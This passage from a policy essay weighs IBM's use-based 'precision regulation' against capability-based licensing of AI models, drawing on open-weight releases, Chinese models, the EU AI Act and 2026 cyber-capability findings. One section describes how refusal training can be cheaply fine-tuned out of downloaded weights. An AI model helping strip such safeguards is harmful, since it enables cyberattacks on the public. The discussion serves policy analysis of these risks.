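Meta has also wavered on openness. Its Llama 2 was one of the open models the Alliance celebrated at its launch, but in April 2026 Meta released the first of its Muse Spark models as a closed product. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in September Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of version 1.3, its most capable model at the time. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as free for many developers, under a licence with "limited commercial terms". Meta still publishes strong models but no longer releases its best ones openly by default.

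### What IBM gains from open models

IBM has a good business reason to want plenty of cheap models. In 2019 it paid $34 billion for Red Hat, which makes its money by supporting and maintaining software, such as Linux, that anyone can copy. The same approach can work for AI. If the model costs little, a client has more to spend on hosting it, connecting it to company data and monitoring it with a product like watsonx.governance. PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* gave much the same explanation for open-sourcing models, which is that companies sell products and services on top while outside researchers improve the underlying technology.

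IBM also makes its own open models, called Granite. Around the start of December 2026 it released two that convert documents, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. The larger has 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. IBM has also built an open model with NASA that helps researchers map lunar craters and look for ice (Lojo, 2026, *NASA and IBM Launch Open AI Model for Lunar Research*). A licensing requirement for powerful models would almost certainly not cover products like these. IBM has more at stake in the large open models that other companies make and IBM's clients want to run.

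On 11 August 2026, IBM announced a multi-year agreement under which Together AI, another founding member of the Alliance, would run open models for businesses on IBM's cloud (IBM, 2026). Two days later it announced a partnership to bring OpenAI's technology into banks, governments, telecoms companies and retailers (IBM, 2026), so it can evidently make money from closed models too. But a company that resells other firms' models is in a weak position if only two or three firms make them, and open models give it an alternative when a supplier raises its prices.

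None of this refutes Krishna, because whether licences burden small firms more than large ones depends on the costs, not on who raises the question. Altman also had an interest, since OpenAI could have afforded a licence more easily than most of its competitors. But Krishna's argument leaves out the risks of releasing weights.

### The safety objection

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. If someone later finds that the model gives useful help with a cyberattack, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. A company that runs a closed model can change it for every customer at once, watch for suspicious requests and ban the people who make them.

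The safeguards inside an open model are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights that users download. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples of answering such requests until it stops refusing. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that removing the safeguards from one powerful model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

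That model came from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026 an American developer found that it could build complete cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, without human help. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cited breaches that autumn at South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, also a Chinese company. The breaches make the danger hard to dismiss as theoretical, though they don't prove that the attacker needed an open model.

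IBM has never denied that such misuse could happen. In October 2023 Krishna called terrorism, bioterrorism and cyberattacks with AI "a good topic to worry about", according to Armitage (2023). But IBM argues that openness also makes AI safer. Alessandro Curioni, the director of its Zurich laboratory, wrote in 2024 in the World Economic Forum's *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone* that more people can examine an open model, so they find and fix its faults sooner, as they do with Linux. He added that openness spreads the benefits of basic advances more widely, and that "open does not mean ungoverned", since companies should monitor both open and closed models.

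Part of this has independent support. MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks and is a founding member of the Alliance, told the US government in 2024 that developers must remain free to release open weights because safety research depends on them. The NTIA, the federal agency that had asked for comments, accepted that open weights might speed up safety research, but said they might also increase "the scale and likelihood of harms from advanced models".

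The comparison with Linux is only partly right. A programmer can read a line of Linux code and see what it does, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, likewise told the agency that open weights bring only some of the benefits of open-source software. Curioni also assumed that researchers would have the data they need to fix problems, but many developers publish weights without the training data. Monitoring works only for organisations that want to follow the rules, such as banks, because a criminal running an open model will not install a fix.

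Openness therefore improves safety most when users want to correct a fault, such as bias in a lending model. It helps much less against deliberate misuse, and the balance of benefit and risk gets worse as models become more capable. Curioni conceded that not all AI should be open, but he did not say who should decide which models stay closed. Licensing would give the government that decision, which otherwise belongs to the developer. Meta, for example, gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and released it after it passed the company's own tests.

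### Chinese open models and the 2026 debate

By 2026 the American debate about open models was largely about China. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had used them for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

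The chairmen compared the trend with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They thought AI models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warned that the low prices might not last, since some Chinese developers had begun requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Among other things, they recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

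This is good news for IBM, whose case for open models now has powerful Republican support. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The AI Alliance has adjusted its pitch accordingly, with an autumn event in Washington on open source's role in American AI leadership.

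But the chairmen's report combines two different worries. One is that Beijing could influence the models or make American companies dependent on them, and American alternatives would reduce that risk. The other is that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model, including one made in the United States. The chairmen's evidence on cyberattacks therefore supports some control over the release of powerful weights, whichever country they come from, and Krishna's argument about the costs of licensing does not address that evidence.

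## Can rules on uses govern a general-purpose model?

The main objection to precision regulation is that a general-purpose model has no single use. A credit-scoring system does one job, so a regulator can work out in advance whom it might harm. Even before anyone chooses a use for it, a model that writes menus, loan summaries and computer code has some abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands, so rules based on use may come too late.

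Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, raised this question with Montgomery at the 2023 hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, she said that people can ask an AI tool for a funny joke and then ask the same tool for something like election fraud. She did not see how to tell the two apart under a "use model". Hirono was running out of time, and Montgomery never answered her directly.

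Montgomery wanted Congress to define the highest-risk uses of AI, but Booker also pointed out that "we don't know all of them." A list written in 2023 could include lending and elections, but not uses that nobody had thought of yet.

### IBM's reply

Montgomery had already given most of IBM's answer to other senators. She told Durbin that the law should regulate AI at the point of risk, which is "the point at which technology meets society". When Coons asked about elections, she said the data and performance of any algorithm used in them should be disclosed. On this view, Hirono's two requests differ because only one touches an election, which the law can treat as a high-risk use.

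In her written testimony, Montgomery argued that regulating generative AI "in a vacuum" would arbitrarily hinder innovation and limit the technology's benefits. She added that rules on uses still work when the technology changes. For example, a ban on discriminatory lending applies whether the lender uses a spreadsheet or a model that doesn't exist yet.

IBM developed the argument in a 2023 white paper, *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, by Montgomery, Rossi and Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab. In a summary, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, the three concede that these models can pose new risks and amplify old ones, but they still want rules to depend on risk and context and to focus on deployers. They ask policymakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks carefully. Only the last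 request directly addresses dangers that nobody has yet tied to a use, and it would not restrict anyone.

The idea that risk depends heavily on use has good support. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) calls use "the primary determinant of possible risks" and proposes a method for finding a foundation model's risks from its intended use. But the method needs an intended use to start from. IBM acknowledges this difficulty in its own catalogue of AI risks. *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* (2025) warns that a model's risks may be hard to determine and mitigate when its intended use is "insufficiently specified". Developers that release general-purpose models to the public usually face this problem.

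Montgomery's comparison of AI with a wrench also fails here, because a wrench adds little to what its owner knows, whereas a model can supply a skill its user lacks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Governments already regulate some things for what they can do, whatever their intended use. American laboratories, for example, must register before they may hold certain dangerous pathogens, even if they only want to develop a vaccine. The disagreement with IBM is therefore about whether any AI models are dangerous enough to be regulated in the same way.

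### One model, three users

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model. A restaurant uses it for a chatbot, a lender uses it to help assess loan applications, and a criminal downloads a copy to break into company networks. IBM's 2023 framework, together with existing law, would work as follows:

| | Restaurant | Lender | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty? | The restaurant | The lender | The criminal |
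| What is it? | Tell customers they are talking to AI | Assess the system's impact, test for bias and keep monitoring | Obey the laws against hacking |
| When does it apply? | While the chatbot is in service | Before the system affects applicants and throughout its use | At all times, but police usually act after an attack |
| Can it prevent harm? | Yes, though little is at stake | Yes, if the lender tests properly and fixes what it finds | Only by deterrence; otherwise it punishes |

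The framework works well for the lender, which knows its applicants, wants to stay in business and can correct a biased system before it rejects anyone, but it does almost nothing about the criminal. The developer is the only other party that could have acted in time. The disclosure duties Montgomery proposed would have applied to the developer, but she did not ask for a law requiring developers to test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, or to withhold a model that could.

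A criminal is easier to detect if they have to use a model on the developer's own servers. Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that OpenAI could detect someone generating misleading election tweets in bulk, even if a single tweet was acceptable. This partly answers Hirono, because the pattern of requests can reveal a use that one request does not. But such detection works only while the developer runs the model itself.

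Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the harmful act. Altman said it should forbid both, and called this "defense in depth". The European Union has since moved towards a similar combination.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act began mainly as a law on uses of AI. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and sets fewer requirements for other uses. Montgomery told Coons that the Act's conception was "very consistent" with precision regulation. That fairly described the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but five days before the hearing, committees of the European Parliament had voted to add duties for developers of foundation models.

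A version of those duties survived in the political agreement of December 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asked at the time whether the EU had departed from its original risk-based approach. It had, at least in part, because the final law regulates some models before anyone has decided how to use them.

The duties have two levels. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ basic arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

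The second level covers models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs at this level if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers who publish the weights are not exempt from these duties.

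#### What IBM said and signed

IBM supported the law despite these additions. In May 2024, in IBM's *The EU AI Act Is About to Hit the Books*, Montgomery and Leclerc welcomed the Act and its risk-based approach. They noted that it did not class generative AI as high-risk, "although certain usage requirements must be met". The phrase "usage requirements" understates the change, because many of the Act's requirements for general-purpose models apply to their developers.

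Ana Paula Assis, who chaired IBM's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, was more direct in *Roadmap to AI compliance now a top priority*, published by Kaye. She explained that advanced models posing a systemic risk would need additional evaluations, and said IBM considered the Act's framework "appropriate". After the Act came into force that August, Leclerc said the focus should be on "ensuring it works in practice", Chanthadavong reported in *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative*.

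IBM also signed the 2025 code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties on general-purpose models. It was among the first 26 signatories, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Kroet, 2025). Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code went beyond the Act. IBM's signature shows that it can tolerate duties on developers, but not that it wanted them, because the duties bind companies whether or not they sign.

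The most demanding part of the code probably costs IBM little. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* says that the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* names Granite as a general-purpose model, but Granite models are small. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from. IBM trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0 on about 12 trillion tokens:

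6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is enough to count as general-purpose, but only about a seventeenth of the systemic-risk figure.

IBM had already made a broader promise about capabilities when it signed the safety commitments of the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Signatories agreed to define the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes the company's governance and its testing of Granite as consistent with the commitments' aims, but names no such threshold. The omission matters less for small models, but without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell what would make IBM withhold a model.

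#### Which duties apply now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order changes and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

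New transparency rules took effect on the same day. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, wrote that they should help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system. The restaurant's chatbot therefore now has to identify itself as AI unless that is already obvious.

The lender's duties were also due to start that day. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Negotiators agreed on a package of amendments in May 2026. The rules that most resemble IBM's proposal therefore probably do not apply to the lender yet, while the duties on developers are already in force.

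Those duties give the EU a chance to prevent the criminal's attack, but they do not guarantee that it will. A developer can release a model without the European Commission's permission. If the developer misjudges the danger and publishes the weights, the Commission can fine it but cannot recover the copies. Prevention therefore depends largely on what happens before release. The Commission reports that its AI Office has been receiving information from developers and discussing their safety practices with them since 2025. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

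### Evidence from 2026

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. This does not prove that the models would get past a real company's security team, but it is consistent with the case of Zhipu's open model, which could build complete cyber exploits without human help.

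Both cases are difficult for IBM's position, because testers could find the danger without knowing what any customer would do with the models. A list of high-risk uses would not have revealed it. Yet IBM is right that a ban on the capability would block useful work, since a bank could use the same model to find weaknesses in its own network. The two cases are a reason to make developers test for such abilities and control who gets access to them, but they don't justify a ban.

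In November 2026 Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on AI systems' capabilities. Like Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, this would base the rules on what a model can do rather than how it is used. But agreed limits are easy to break unless someone enforces them.

### Where to set the threshold

Any rule of this kind needs a measure of capability. The EU uses training compute, which is fairly easy to check and which a developer can estimate before training begins. But compute becomes a less accurate measure as methods improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It would be just as dangerous but would fall below the EU's threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk once someone has noticed it.

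Direct tests such as the UK institute's come closest to measuring the danger. But they take expert work, and when a test finds no danger, that may mean only that the testers did not find the best way to use the model. It would probably work best to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what safeguards each one needs.

Under IBM's approach, someone still has to decide which uses are high-risk, and the EU has found this difficult. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the May 2026 amendments narrowed the rules for AI in products. A function that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety.

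### What risk regulation leaves out

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, raises a different objection in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that risk regulation usually aims to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should. She also says it works best on harms that regulators can count, can make political choices look technical, and rarely compensates people who have been hurt. These criticisms apply to rules on capability as well as to IBM's rules on uses, since both begin by assessing risk.

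A lender's impact assessment illustrates most of them. It can compare how often the model wrongly rejects men and women, but it cannot easily measure the experience of losing a home because of a decision that nobody will explain. Someone also has to decide how large a difference in error rates is acceptable, which is a judgement about fairness even if the assessment presents it as a number.

Kaminski's first criticism applies less to the EU, which bans some uses outright. Montgomery cited those bans with apparent approval when Kennedy asked her for specific rules, so precision regulation can include bans. Compensation is a bigger gap. Montgomery agreed at the hearing that a duty of care fits a private right of action, but in later written answers she asked for enforcement by agencies instead. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. A revised EU directive on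 defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will cover software, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A diner whom a chatbot misleads about nuts may be able to claim under it, but a rejected loan applicant will still have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.
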